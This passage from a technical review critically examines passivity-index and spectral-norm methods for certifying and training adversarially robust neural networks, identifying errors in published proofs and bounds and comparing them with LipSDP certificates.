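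The test does much worse on gain, because a gain bound needs a positive δ and this matrix doesn't allow one. Simply multiplying the two gains gives the correct value of 1.

Aquino and colleagues restate the test for neural networks but print δᵢ with the wrong sign in the middle of the diagonal. This is presumably a misprint, since their proof applies the earlier result. Take y = −u, which satisfies the two-index condition with ν₁ = 1 and δ₁ = −2, followed by y = u, which satisfies it with ν₂ = 0 and δ₂ = 1. The middle entry should be −2, so the cascade should fail the test, but the printed sign makes the entry 2, and the test then wrongly certifies that the cascade, y = −u, is passive.

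### Why quasi-dominance cannot certify passivity

Yu and Antsaklis do not compute eigenvalues. They require the matrix to be quasi-dominant, and Rahnama and colleagues adopt this requirement for neural networks. A matrix with entries mᵢⱼ is quasi-dominant if there are positive numbers pᵢ such that, in every row,

mᵢᵢpᵢ ≥ the sum of |mᵢⱼ|pⱼ over all other columns j.

A symmetric quasi-dominant matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so quasi-dominance is sufficient for the test. But quasi-dominance depends only on the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries, so it still holds when the two corner entries change from ½ to −½. That change gives the matrix for testing −f, the network f with its output multiplied by −1. Quasi-dominance therefore certifies the same indices for f and −f.

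That rules out passivity, because if f and −f are both passive, Δu·Δy must be zero for every pair of inputs. But whatever indices the layers have, some positive multiple of the identity satisfies each layer's condition, and a cascade of such multiples has a positive Δu·Δy. So quasi-dominance can never certify that a network is passive. Nor can it certify that both of a network's indices are positive, which is what Rahnama and colleagues intend to use it for.

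Their summary of the test hides this problem. It requires δᵢ + νᵢ₊₁ > 1 for neighbouring layers, which covers the middle rows when all the pᵢ are equal. For the first and last rows it requires only ν₁ > ν and δₙ > δ, but dominance with equal pᵢ requires ν₁ − ν ≥ 1 and δₙ − δ ≥ 1.

Even when quasi-dominance certifies a pair of indices, they may not constrain the map at all. For the two rotations, the best equal indices it can certify are δ = ν = −1.25. Every map satisfies the two-index condition with these values, because both are negative and their product exceeds 1/4.

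Computing the eigenvalues avoids these problems, but the test still gives every layer the same weight. As a result, three identity layers with δ = ν = 0.5 fail the test for passivity, although their cascade is the identity. For scalar changes of 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, the three supply rates sum to −2/3, while Δ₀·Δ₃ is −1, which is smaller. Identity layers cannot produce these changes, but the test has to allow for them. Multiplying each supply rate by 1.5 before adding them solves the problem in this case. Any positive weights are valid, because a sum of non-negative numbers with positive weights is still non-negative.

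### The secant criterion

Weights are central to the secant criterion, which comes from the study of biological feedback loops. It concerns n systems in a ring, with one change of sign on the way round, where system i has a positive output index δᵢ. The loop is stable if

1/(δ₁δ₂…δₙ) < 1/cos(180°/n)ⁿ.

In *A notion of passivity gain and a generalization of the "secant condition" for stability*, Sontag gives the right side of the secant condition as 8 for three systems, 4 for four and about 2.88 for five. It falls towards 1 as the number of systems, n, grows. A criterion based on gain alone would require the product of the gains to be below 1 for every n. *A Generalisation of the Secant Criterion* (2023) derives both criteria from a single criterion for loops of linear systems.

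Arcak proves in *Diagonal Stability for a Class of Interconnected Passive Systems* that suitable weights for the supply rates exist exactly when the secant criterion holds. *A passivity-based stability criterion for a class of interconnected systems* (2007) describes the calculation as a check on whether the systems' excess passivity outweighs the loss caused by connecting them.

Arcak also applies the result to an open cascade. For static layers, Sontag's argument with angles gives the same answer. With νᵢ = 0, each layer satisfies

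|Δᵢ| ≤ |Δᵢ₋₁|·cos θᵢ/δᵢ,

where θᵢ is now the actual angle between Δᵢ₋₁ and Δᵢ. A layer that turns a change a long way must therefore also shrink it, relative to the limit 1/δᵢ. If Δ₀·Δₙ is negative, let ψ be the angle between Δₙ and −Δ₀. The angles θ₁, …, θₙ and ψ then sum to at least 180°, because together they lead from Δ₀ to −Δ₀. The product of their n + 1 cosines is largest when all the angles are equal, so the cascade has an input index of at least

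ν = −cos(180°/(n + 1))ⁿ⁺¹/(δ₁δ₂…δₙ).

For a 60° rotation with ν = 0, the largest possible δ is 0.5. The formula for two layers gives −0.125/0.25 = −0.5, which is exactly the index of the 120° rotation. The formula is less accurate for the MathWorks example, where it gives −2.42 instead of the true value of −1.29.

If every layer has δ = 1, the formula gives −0.125 for two layers, −0.25 for three, −0.42 for five and −0.63 for ten. The value approaches −1 as depth increases. Since such layers have a gain of at most 1, multiplying their gains already shows that the index is at least −1. Passivity therefore adds less information as networks get deeper.

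In their workshop paper, Rahnama and colleagues use the mirror image of this result, which assumes positive input indices νᵢ for the layers and gives the cascade a negative output index, −ρ. A negative output index does not limit the gain, but they derive a gain bound from an additional term, −ε times the sum of the squared output changes. They treat ε as a design parameter, and their bound requires ε > ρ. However, the inequality that introduces ε must hold for all changes. Setting every change except Δₙ to zero reduces it to −ρ|Δₙ|² ≤ −ε|Δₙ|², so ε can be at most ρ and the bound never applies. No such bound can exist, because the layer y = ku satisfies the condition with νᵢ = 1 for every k ≥ 1, so three of these layers can multiply a perturbation by any factor of 1 or more.

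### Can an excess in one layer offset a shortage in another?

Rahnama and colleagues write that excess robustness in one layer may compensate for a lack of it in another. This is true of gains, since a layer with a gain of 4 followed by one with a gain of 0.25 gives a network with a gain of at most 1.

When a guarantee is based on passivity indices, the other layers cannot be relied on to compensate for one with a poor index. If one layer has a negative index, a map that is not passive can satisfy that layer's condition. The other layers, however large their excess of passivity, could all be positive multiples of the identity, which rescale a change without altering its direction, so the cascade would not be passive either. A network is therefore guaranteed to be passive only if every layer's indices are non-negative, and even that is not enough, as the two rotations show. Similarly, a layer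 whose output index is zero or negative may have an arbitrarily large gain, which the other layers may not cancel.

One layer can undo another. For example, a rotation by 60° followed by a rotation by −60° is the identity. But both rotations have the same indices, so the indices cannot distinguish this pair from two 60° rotations in the same direction.

*Matrix-Valued Passivity Indices* describes how one system's excess passivity can make up for another's shortage in a feedback loop. This also works when two maps receive the same input and their outputs are added, as in a skip connection, because their inner products Δu·Δy add as well. In a cascade, each layer's inner product involves a different pair of changes, so an excess in one layer does not cancel a shortage in another.

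Rahnama and colleagues also infer from the matrix test that the first and last layers affect robustness most, because ν₁ and δₙ appear beside the network's own indices. The gain does not support this inference. In a ReLU or leaky ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights of any one layer doubles the output for every input, and therefore doubles the gain.

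## Training with spectral-norm limits derived from passivity indices

Rahnama and colleagues built a training method on the passivity indices of single layers, although these rarely give useful indices for a whole network. The method assigns a pair of indices to each layer before training, converts the pair into a limit on the spectral norm of that layer's weights, and enforces the limit during training. Networks trained this way usually withstand attacks somewhat better than unrestricted ones. However, the limits do not give a network the indices it was designed to have, and the trained networks lack them according to the published measurements.

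### An adversary who adds one number

In their first paper on the subject, the 2019 workshop paper, Rahnama and colleagues consider an adversary who adds the same number t to every input entry. They look for a condition on the weights that gives a layer a positive input index ν against such changes. Let rᵢ be the sum of the weights into unit i, and sᵢ the slope of its activation. For small t, the output of unit i changes by sᵢrᵢt, so a layer with n inputs and n outputs has

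Δu·Δy = t²(s₁r₁ + … + sₙrₙ) and |Δu|² = nt².

They replace every slope with a, the smaller of the leaky ReLU's two slopes, and conclude that the layer has input index ν if the sum of all its weights exceeds nν/a.

The replacement is safe only if no rᵢ is negative. For example, if a = 0.5 and two units have r₁ = 3 and r₂ = −2, the weights sum to 1, so the paper's condition allows any ν below 0.25. But where the first unit has slope 0.5 and the second has slope 1, Δu·Δy is −0.5t², so ν can be at most −0.25.

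The condition also covers only changes that are equal in every entry, and the entries of a hidden layer generally change by different amounts even when the input entries all change by the same amount. For example, a 2 × 2 layer whose weights are all 1 meets the condition for ν just below 1 when a = 0.5. If its two inputs change by 1 and −1, its output does not change, which is impossible with a positive ν.

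A more basic problem is that the condition asks for large weights. A positive input index sets a minimum sensitivity, and the training penalty,

max(nν/a − sum of the weights, 0),

is zero however large the weights become. The experiments used ν = 1, a = 0.5 and hidden layers of 10 units, so the 100 weights between two hidden layers should sum to at least 20. If each weight is 0.2, a layer whose units are all active doubles an equal-entry change. Twelve such layers multiply it by 4,096, and the penalty is still zero.

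The paper's final bound for an n-layer network is

|Δₙ|² ≤ β|Δ₀|² / (2(ε − ρ − 1/(2β))),

where −ρ is the output index of the cascade. The proof says only that some positive ε exists, but the paper then lets the reader choose ε and β "almost arbitrarily", provided that the denominator is positive. With β = 1 and ε = ρ + 50.5, the bound says that the output changes by at most a tenth as much as the input. With ε = ρ + 5000.5 it says a hundredth, for the same network. In fact ε can never exceed ρ, so no permissible choice makes the denominator positive.

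The free choice of ε also undermines a comparison with earlier work. Rahnama and colleagues describe a known bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, as a special case of their expression, obtained by choosing ε and β so that the two are equal. But ε can be chosen to make their expression equal any positive number.

They tested networks with 2, 6 and 12 hidden layers on six regression tasks, including predicting house prices, the position of a CT slice in the body and the risk score of a computer program. For each test input they searched for the most damaging t, and in their plots no output change exceeded the bound. The text gives no values for ε and β, so readers cannot recompute the bound. A different ε would have moved the bound, so the absence of violations is not evidence for the theorem.

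### From indices to a limit on each layer

Their second paper, first posted in 2019 and published in 2020 at the computer-vision conference CVPR, allows any perturbation of a given Euclidean length. It calls incremental finite gain IIFG (instantaneously incrementally finite-gain) and the two-index condition IIFOFP (incrementally input feed-forward output feedback passive). "Instantaneously" means that the inequality holds at each moment, not just in total over time.

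According to the paper's Theorem 3, a leaky ReLU layer with weight matrix W satisfies the two-index condition if

‖W‖ ≤ 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, δ is positive and δν is at most 1/4.

Rahnama and colleagues first choose the δ and ν they want for the whole network. They then choose indices for the layers using the quasi-dominance version of the cascade test and compute each layer's spectral-norm limit from Theorem 3. During training they estimate the spectral norms by power iteration and regularise each layer towards its limit. In at least one case they used cross-validation to select a final limit below the theorem's value.

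They argue that pooling layers, which replace each small window of values by its maximum or average, need no limit because pooling cannot increase the length of a change in its input. That is correct if the windows do not overlap. In the original AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, neighbouring windows overlap, and a single value can be the maximum of four windows. Changing that value changes four outputs by the same amount, which doubles the length of the change.

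### What the proof of the layer limit establishes

The proof of Theorem 3 starts from the supply rate

s = Δu·Δy − δ|Δy|² − ν|Δu|²,

which must never be negative. Since Δu·Δy ≤ |Δu|²/(2δ) + δ|Δy|²/2, it follows that

s ≤ (1/(2δ) + |ν|)|Δu|² − (δ/2)|Δy|².

The proof then limits W so that the right side is non-negative, and concludes that s is non-negative too. This does not follow, because the right side is only an upper bound on s and can be positive when s is negative. A layer with a limited gain need not have the indices. The converse does hold, because if a layer has the indices, then s ≥ 0, so the right side is also non-negative, which limits the gain.

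The layer with W = −cI, where c > 0, shows that a small spectral norm does not guarantee the two-index condition. Each output moves in the opposite direction to its input, so Δu·Δy is negative for every pair of different inputs, and the layer fails the condition for any positive δ and non-negative ν. Reducing c brings the spectral norm closer to zero, but the layer still fails. Even W = 0, which meets every spectral limit, fails if ν is positive, because the condition becomes 0 ≥ ν|Δu|².

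A spectral limit can guarantee a pair of indices if ν is negative. In a square layer with spectral norm at most g, Δu·Δy is at least −g|Δu|² and |Δy| is at most g|Δu|, so the condition holds whenever

g + δg² ≤ |ν|.

For δ = 1 and ν = −2, the corrected rule allows a spectral norm of up to 1, whereas Theorem 3 would allow 5. The limit cannot be higher than 1, because W = −cI is a counterexample for any c above 1. The corrected rule is of little use for the original purpose, since Rahnama and colleagues recommend making both indices positive, and no spectral-norm limit can guarantee that.

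The proof also uses the spectral norm where it should use its square. The activation cannot lengthen a change, so |Δy|² ≤ ‖W‖²|Δu|², and the algebra gives a limit on ‖W‖². The proof replaces ‖W‖² with ρ(W), which is called the spectral radius in the proof and the spectral norm in the theorem. The stated reason is that the two are almost equal, but a positive number equals its square only if it is 1. With δ = 0.90 and ν = 0.27, the algebra supports ‖W‖² ≤ 1.83, or ‖W‖ ≤ 1.35, whereas the theorem allows a spectral norm of 1.83.

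Aquino and colleagues, a group that includes Rahnama, later proposed a linear matrix inequality for each layer instead.

### The worked parameter example

An appendix shows how to choose the parameters for a three-layer MNIST network that should have δ = 1 and ν = 0.24.

| Layer | δ | ν | Limit from Theorem 3 | Limit used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 1.768 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 2.464 | 2.46 |
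| 3 | 1.08 | 0.23 | 1.283 | 1.01 |

The resulting cascade matrix has the rows

(0.03, −½, 0, ½), (−½, 1.24, −½, 0), (0, −½, 1.11, −½), (½, 0, −½, 0.08).

This matrix is neither quasi-dominant nor positive definite, although Rahnama and colleagues state that it is both. It fails the corner condition because 0.03 × 0.08 = 0.0024, and the product must be at least 1/4. Its smallest eigenvalue is about −0.56, whereas a positive definite matrix has only positive eigenvalues. The negative eigenvalue also rules out quasi-dominance.

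The appendix also gives the matrix's spectral norm, 1.791, and its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), 2.185. Both are correct up to rounding, but neither determines whether the matrix has a negative eigenvalue.

Even if the network's indices only have to be zero, the test does not certify that the network in the example is passive. The first and last diagonal entries become 0.27 and 1.08, and their product, 0.2916, meets the corner condition. But the determinant of the full matrix is about −0.149, so the matrix still has a negative eigenvalue.

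The spectral limits are also far too loose for the target indices. A map with δ = 1 and ν = 0.24 has a gain of at most 0.6, but the three limits used in training multiply to 4.37. The layer norms alone therefore allow a gain about seven times as large as the target indices permit.

### Measured output changes and the printed bounds

To test their bound, Rahnama and colleagues attacked three MNIST networks with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack changes the image in many small steps, each in a direction that increases the network's error, and pulls the image back whenever the total change becomes longer than ε. They report the mean length of the output change and compare it with the bound from their Corollary 2,

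|Δy|² ≤ (1/δ² + 2ν/δ)ε².

For δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, the bracketed term is 1.892 and its square root is 1.375. At ε = 0.1, the bound on |Δy| is 0.138. The paper gives 0.435, which is the square root of 1.892 × 0.1, so the calculation used ε where the corollary has ε². Repeating this error reproduces all nine bounds in the comparison to within 0.003.

| δ and ν | ε | Mean output change | Printed bound | Bound from the corollary |
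|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 and 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.435 | 0.138 |
| 0.89 and 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.413 |
| 0.95 and 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.129 |
| 0.95 and 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.610 | 0.706 | 0.386 |
| 1.1 and 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.352 | 0.111 |
| 1.1 and 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.511 | 0.609 | 0.332 |

All the measured means, including the three at ε = 0.2, are 1.5 to 1.8 times the corollary's bound. Because each mean exceeds the bound, at least one image must exceed it too, so none of the three networks has the indices in its label. The gap is larger with the exact gain bound. The first pair of indices allows a gain of at most 0.594, but the measured mean is 2.44.

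ε appears to be the length of the perturbation, but the printed bounds would be correct if it were the squared length. The corollary writes the squared length as ε², and the description of the attacks calls ε a norm. In the first network, tripling ε increases the output change by a factor of 3.02, as expected if ε is the length. If ε were the squared length, tripling it would lengthen the perturbation by a factor of only 1.73, and the output change should grow by about as much.

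The slip also explains why the bounds look tight. Rahnama and colleagues observe that the output changes approach the bounds as ε grows, and suggest that the bounds could predict a network's worst-case vulnerability. But the printed bounds grow with the square root of ε and the output changes grow with ε itself, so the two must eventually cross. For the first network, they would cross at an ε of about 0.31, just past the last measurement at 0.3.

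The software may have limited the squared spectral norms, as the algebra in the proof requires, rather than the norms themselves. In that case, the gain is bounded by the square root of the product of the layer limits. The settings listed for the first network limit each of its three layers to 1.83. Their product is 6.13, which gives a bound of 2.48, and the measured gain is 2.44. The second network's limits are 1.76, 1.55 and 1.62. Their product is 4.42, which gives a bound of 2.10, and the measured gain is 2.02. These two close matches may be a coincidence. The product of the layer norms is usually well above the true gain, so a measured gain of 2.44 would also be unsurprising if the bound were 6.13.

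Training made the outputs less sensitive whichever quantity the software limited. At ε = 0.1, the output of an unrestricted network changed by 1.233 on average, five to seven times as much as in the restricted networks. Smaller output changes alone do not make the restricted networks more robust, because dividing every class score by five would reduce the changes just as much without altering any prediction.

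### Accuracy under attack

Accuracy on attacked images does not depend on the scale of the scores. The most informative tests used AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with 100 PGD steps and perturbations of length 0.1 to 0.4. These perturbations are small, since pixel values covered a range of 1 and a change of length 0.4 spread evenly over the image moves each value by less than 2/255.

At ε = 0.4, the best of three restricted networks classified 51.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 36.7% for the unrestricted network. When training also included adversarial examples made with PGD, the best restricted network reached 64.3% and the unrestricted one 57.3%. The restrictions helped little or not at all against weak attacks. At ε = 0.1, the network that scored 51.0% at ε = 0.4 classified 72.0% of the images correctly, slightly fewer than the unrestricted network's 73.0%.

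Rahnama and colleagues also compare their accuracy of at least 73% at ε = 0.1 with the 62% an earlier method achieved. But their network without spectral-norm limits or adversarial training reached 73.0% at the same ε, so the difference from the earlier work probably comes from something else in the set-up.

On SVHN, a restricted ResNet scored 48.8% at ε = 0.4, compared with 43.1% for an unrestricted one. On the much larger ImageNet, a restricted ResNet50 scored 61% at ε = 0.1 and 38% at ε = 0.4, compared with 57% and 34% for an unrestricted one. The ImageNet test used only the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes a single step and is usually weaker than PGD. The ImageNet results include three restricted networks, but the paper's list of ImageNet settings gives the pair of indices for only one of them.

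Some of the baselines are too weak to be useful comparisons. The CIFAR-10 network with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, scored 40.9% at ε = 0.1 and 39.0% at ε = 0.4. It lost little accuracy under the stronger attack, but its scores were so low that it had probably learned too little in training. After adversarial training with FGM, the unrestricted network scored 10.0% at every ε, which is what guessing achieves with ten classes, so that training run evidently failed.

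They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that causes an error by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for not causing an error. On CIFAR-10, the restricted networks scored 30.2% to 33.5% and the unrestricted one 26.5%. On MNIST, two restricted networks scored about 47%, but the third scored 37.5%, slightly below the unrestricted network's 38.2%. In a second set of results, accuracies reached 97.5%, but the initial weight on causing an error was zero. The attack therefore started by minimising only the perturbation's size, so these high scores are little evidence of robustness.

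### Separate limits or a smaller product?

Rahnama and colleagues credit much of the improvement to giving each layer its own limit. They argue that earlier methods, which used the same limit for every layer, restrict the intermediate layers too much. To test this, they trained AlexNets with uniform limits of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0 and compared them with three networks whose limits differ between layers.

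The product of each network's five limits suggests a simpler explanation. The table shows this comparison alongside the earlier CIFAR-10 results. All results are under PGD attacks, without adversarial training.

| Limits on the five layers | Product | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.0% | 36.7% |
| 2.52 (four layers), 2.02 | 81 | 74.3% | 41.5% |
| 2.0 (all layers) | 32 | 71.7% | 50.0% |
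| 2.02 (four layers), 1.76 | 29 | 73.1% | 50.4% |
| 1.76, 2.46 (three layers), 1.01 | 26 | 72.0% | 51.0% |
| Three other sets of differing limits | 22 | 72.0–72.2% | 52.0–52.3% |
| 1.6 (all layers) | 10.5 | 66.5% | 52.2% |
| 1.0 (all layers) | 1 | 43.7% | 41.9% |

At ε = 0.4, accuracy rises as the product falls from 81 to 22, whether or not the limits are uniform. Accuracy then levels off, and drops once the limits prevent the network from learning the task. The last three sets of non-uniform limits distribute the sensitivity quite differently, with one allowing 3.14 in the final layer and another only 1.80, but all three products are about 22 and the accuracies are almost the same.

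The paper does not include a uniform limit of about 1.86, which would also give a product of 22 and be the fairest comparison. The closest pair it does include has products of 32 (uniform) and 29 (differing). The network with differing limits is more accurate by 1.4 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 0.4 points at ε = 0.4. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point, and variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. Separate limits may therefore help a little, but these results do not establish that they do.

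The passivity indices also do not explain which limits work. In two of the three networks with a product of 22, the final layer's limit is larger than Theorem 3 permits for the stated indices. The limits are 3.14 and 2.81, while the formula gives 2.14 and 1.83. These two networks performed as well as the third, whose limits all obey the formula.

The product of the spectral-norm limits bounds the network's gain without relying on passivity, provided that the trained weights meet the limits and pooling does not increase the size of the difference between two inputs. For the AlexNets that performed best at ε = 0.4, this bound is between about 10 and 22. For the three networks with a product of 22, the stated passivity indices would imply far smaller gains, of at most 0.59, 0.65 and 0.82.

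### Results with other architectures

Limiting layer norms does not always improve robustness. In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang tested singular value clipping on CIFAR-10. This method limits a convolution's spectral norm by lowering every singular value above a chosen threshold to that threshold. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and let it change each pixel value by up to 1/255. The Euclidean length of such a change can reach 0.22, which is within the range of the AlexNet tests.

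| Architecture | No clipping | Threshold 2.0 | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.7% | 54.1% | 52.2% | 48.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 37.4% | 35.2% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 28.8% | 29.0% | 28.8% | 27.7% |

Clipping helped ResNet-18 at three of the four thresholds and SENet-18 at one. It made VGG-11 and RegNetX less robust at every threshold, and the tightest threshold gave the lowest accuracy for all four architectures. When the attacker could change pixel values by 4/255 or more, all the norm-regularised networks had accuracy close to zero.

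These results show that the benefit seen with AlexNet cannot be assumed for other architectures and attacks. They do not directly contradict the AlexNet experiments, because the attacks use a different norm. ResNet, SENet and RegNet also normally contain batch normalisation, which rescales the output of a convolution and can undo a limit on its weights.

Liang and Huang also measured the layer norms (in the maximum norm) of networks trained on adversarial examples. These networks were much more robust than ordinary ones, but their layer norms were similar or larger, so small layer norms are not necessary for robustness. One reason is that layers can cancel each other's sensitivity. For example, max(−c·max(cu, 0), 0) is zero for every u and every c > 0, so its gain is zero however large its weights are. Another reason is that a network can be very sensitive far from any natural image and still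 respond weakly near the images it has to classify.

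## Certifying a trained network with linear matrix inequalities

A certificate based on a linear matrix inequality (LMI) can use the limits on the activation's slopes and how successive layers align, both of which the product of the layers' spectral norms leaves out. An LMI requires a matrix that depends linearly on some unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues, and standard software can search for values that satisfy it. Here the network is already trained, so its weights are fixed and the unknowns are the coefficients of a proof.

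### From activation slopes to a certificate

Take a network with one hidden layer, y = W₂σ(W₁u + b₁) + b₂. For two inputs that differ by Δu, let Δv = W₁Δu be the change that enters the activations and Δs the change that leaves them, so that Δy = W₂Δs. If the activation's slopes lie between α and β, every neuron i satisfies

(Δsᵢ − αΔvᵢ)(βΔvᵢ − Δsᵢ) ≥ 0,

because the two factors never have opposite signs. For ReLU this becomes Δsᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δsᵢ) ≥ 0, which is the two-index condition with δ = 1 and ν = 0. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, use the name incremental quadratic constraint for conditions of this kind, which are quadratic in the changes and hold for every pair of inputs.

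The next step is to multiply each neuron's inequality by a number λᵢ ≥ 0, called its multiplier, and add the results. The sum is non-negative for all such multipliers, so the proof can use any of them.

The last step, the S-procedure, connects this sum to the property one wants to prove. Let s(Δu, Δy) be the supply rate for that property. One looks for multipliers such that

s(Δu, W₂Δs) − 2Σλᵢ(Δsᵢ − αΔvᵢ)(βΔvᵢ − Δsᵢ) ≥ 0

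for all vectors Δu and Δs, including combinations that the network cannot produce. For the combinations it does produce, the sum is non-negative, so s must be non-negative too. With Δv = W₁Δu, the left side is a quadratic function of Δu and Δs whose matrix depends linearly on the multipliers, so the search is an LMI.

To bound the gain, we take s = γ²|Δu|² − |Δy|². The matrix is then linear in γ² as well, so the software can find the smallest γ² for which suitable multipliers exist. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method as LipSDP. SDP stands for semidefinite program, the problem of minimising a linear function subject to an LMI.

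The same steps work for passivity, with Δu·Δy as the supply rate. For the passive layer y = Wᵀσ(Wu + a) + b described earlier, with ReLU activations, setting every multiplier to ½ reduces the expression to |Δs|², where Δs is the change in the activations' outputs. This is never negative. Hashemi and colleagues give a single LMI that tests any quadratic supply rate for a network of any depth.

### A worked example

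The network y = max(u, 0) − max(u − 1, 0), introduced earlier, has a gain of 1 and a norm product of 2. Both hidden units receive the same change Δu, and Δy = Δs₁ − Δs₂. With both multipliers equal to 1, the S-procedure requires

γ²Δu² − (Δs₁ − Δs₂)² − 2Δs₁(Δu − Δs₁) − 2Δs₂(Δu − Δs₂) ≥ 0.

For γ = 1 the left side equals (Δu − Δs₁ − Δs₂)², so the inequality always holds. The LMI therefore proves that the gain is at most 1, and this bound is exact.

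If both multipliers equal λ, the smallest valid γ² is λ when λ is at least 1, and no γ works when λ is below 1. Replacing the ReLUs with absolute values changes each neuron's inequality to Δu² − Δsᵢ² ≥ 0, and the best bound is then 2. The ReLU bound is 1 instead of 2 only because the ReLU inequality uses the fact that a ReLU's slope cannot be negative.

### Deep networks and a variant that fails

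For a deep network, LipSDP collects the changes at the input and in all the hidden layers into one vector and adds up the inequalities of all neurons. The size of the matrix is therefore the number of inputs plus the number of hidden units. Fazlyab and colleagues describe three variants. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier for each neuron, and LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, which is faster but less accurate. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons and was meant to be the most accurate.

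LipSDP-Network is wrong, as Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. It assumes that any two neurons with the same activation satisfy

(Δs₁ − Δs₂)(Δv₁ − Δv₂ − Δs₁ + Δs₂) ≥ 0.

In the worked example Δv₁ = Δv₂, so the left side is −(Δs₁ − Δs₂)². Moving u from 0 to 1 makes it −1. With this false inequality and a multiplier of 1, the LMI is feasible at γ = 0, which wrongly implies that the output never changes.

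The error is in the proof of the paper's first lemma. The slope limits apply to the activation's values at any two points, but Δs₁ − Δs₂ involves four points, two for each neuron. The proof shifts the activation so that each neuron's curve passes through the origin, which gives the neurons different curves. It then applies a result that requires all the neurons to have the same curve.

Pauli and colleagues give two counterexamples of their own. The first is a network of two tanh units that closely follows a cosine. The LMI is also feasible for this network with an arbitrarily small γ. In the second, they evaluate the lemma's inequality for ReLU at two points. They print the result as −2, but it is −3, which also refutes the lemma.

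The remedy is to keep only the single-neuron multipliers, which form a diagonal matrix. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) adopts this restriction for the same reason. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still uses the original lemma's multipliers, so anyone who implements LipSDP from a summary should check which multipliers it uses.

Pauli and colleagues also use the corrected LMI during training. Their method alternates between ordinary training steps and a semidefinite program that adjusts a second copy of the weights so that this copy satisfies the chosen gain bound at every iteration. The condition is linear in the weights only if the multipliers stay fixed and the lower slope α is 0.

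### How large a network LipSDP can handle

On a 9-core computer with 16 GB of memory, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000 units. The time grew nearly as the cube of the width. LipSDP-Layer took about two thirds as long for the 3,000-unit layer.

The largest network that Fazlyab and colleagues tested had 500 hidden layers of 100 units each. Certifying it took about 12 minutes, or 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. They split the network into pieces of five layers and multiplied the bounds for the pieces, which brings back some of the looseness of the norm product.

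They also trained MNIST classifiers with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations to the same 97% accuracy. The leaky ReLU classifiers had larger gain bounds. This is further evidence against the claim that leaky ReLU makes a network more robust, although the comparison is between bounds, not true gains.

### One LMI for each layer

Aquino and colleagues avoid the large matrix by applying the S-procedure to one layer at a time. For a layer y = σ(Wu + b), the desired supply rate is the one for the two-index condition, Δu·Δy − δ|Δy|² − ν|Δu|². Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers, m = (α + β)/2 and p = αβ. The layer has the indices δ and ν if some Λ gives the matrix with block rows

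(Λ − δI, ½I − mΛW) and (½I − mWᵀΛ, pWᵀΛW − νI)

no negative eigenvalues. For ReLU, p is zero and the last block is −νI, so ν cannot be positive, as the analysis of single layers already showed.

This test is exact for the leaky ReLU layer with rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1.25). The LMI certifies passivity whenever the slope for negative inputs is at least 0.25, the same range found earlier. At a slope of 0.25, the LMI holds with both multipliers equal to 16/9.

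Enforcing the LMI in training would require solving a semidefinite program again and again, so Aquino and colleagues derive a limit on the spectral norm that guarantees it. For ReLU and negative ν the limit is

‖W‖ ≤ 2(|ν| − ½)/(δ + |ν|).

This limit is valid, unlike the spectral-norm limit of Rahnama and colleagues, but it can be very strict. It requires ν below −½ and never allows a norm of 2, no matter how weak the desired indices are. The rule g + δg² ≤ |ν| from the previous section gives the largest norm g that is safe for every square layer. The table compares the two limits for δ = 0.4.

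| ν | Limit of Aquino and colleagues | Largest safe limit |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.43 |
| −2 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| −100 | 1.98 | 14.6 |

### Which sector did the experiments use?

In their experiments, Aquino and colleagues choose ν = −2 and δ = 0.4 for the whole network and state that this restricts it to a sector of about (−0.215, 0.465). Their own formula for the slopes gives something else:

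(1 ± √(1 + 3.2))/0.8 = −1.31 and 3.81.

The printed sector corresponds to a different pair of indices, ν = −0.4 and δ = 4. It limits the gain to 0.465, whereas the stated indices limit it only to 3.81.

The method could not have certified the printed sector. The network's ν would be −0.4, and the cascade test requires the first layer's ν to be greater than that. But if the first layer has fewer outputs than inputs, as is usual for image classifiers, the spectral-norm limit requires its ν to be below −0.5. The stated pair, −2 and 0.4, does not have this conflict.

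The cascade matrix also has the sign error in δᵢ described earlier. As printed, it would require a positive ν in every layer after the first, because the paper's spectral-norm limit assumes that every δ is positive. That would contradict the paper's advice to allow negative ν.

With the sign corrected, the cascade test and the spectral-norm limit together are much stricter than one would expect from the sector. For three ReLU layers, they require the product of the spectral norms to be below 0.76. That product is itself an upper bound on the network's gain, and it is at most about a fifth of the 3.81 bound obtained from the network's indices.

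The experiments used a three-layer network on MNIST and an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, both with leaky ReLU activations of slope 0.1. The attacks were single-step gradient and PGD, with strengths from 0.1 to 0.5. In the plots, networks with limited spectral norms were more accurate under attack than unrestricted networks and networks with weight decay, especially at high strengths.

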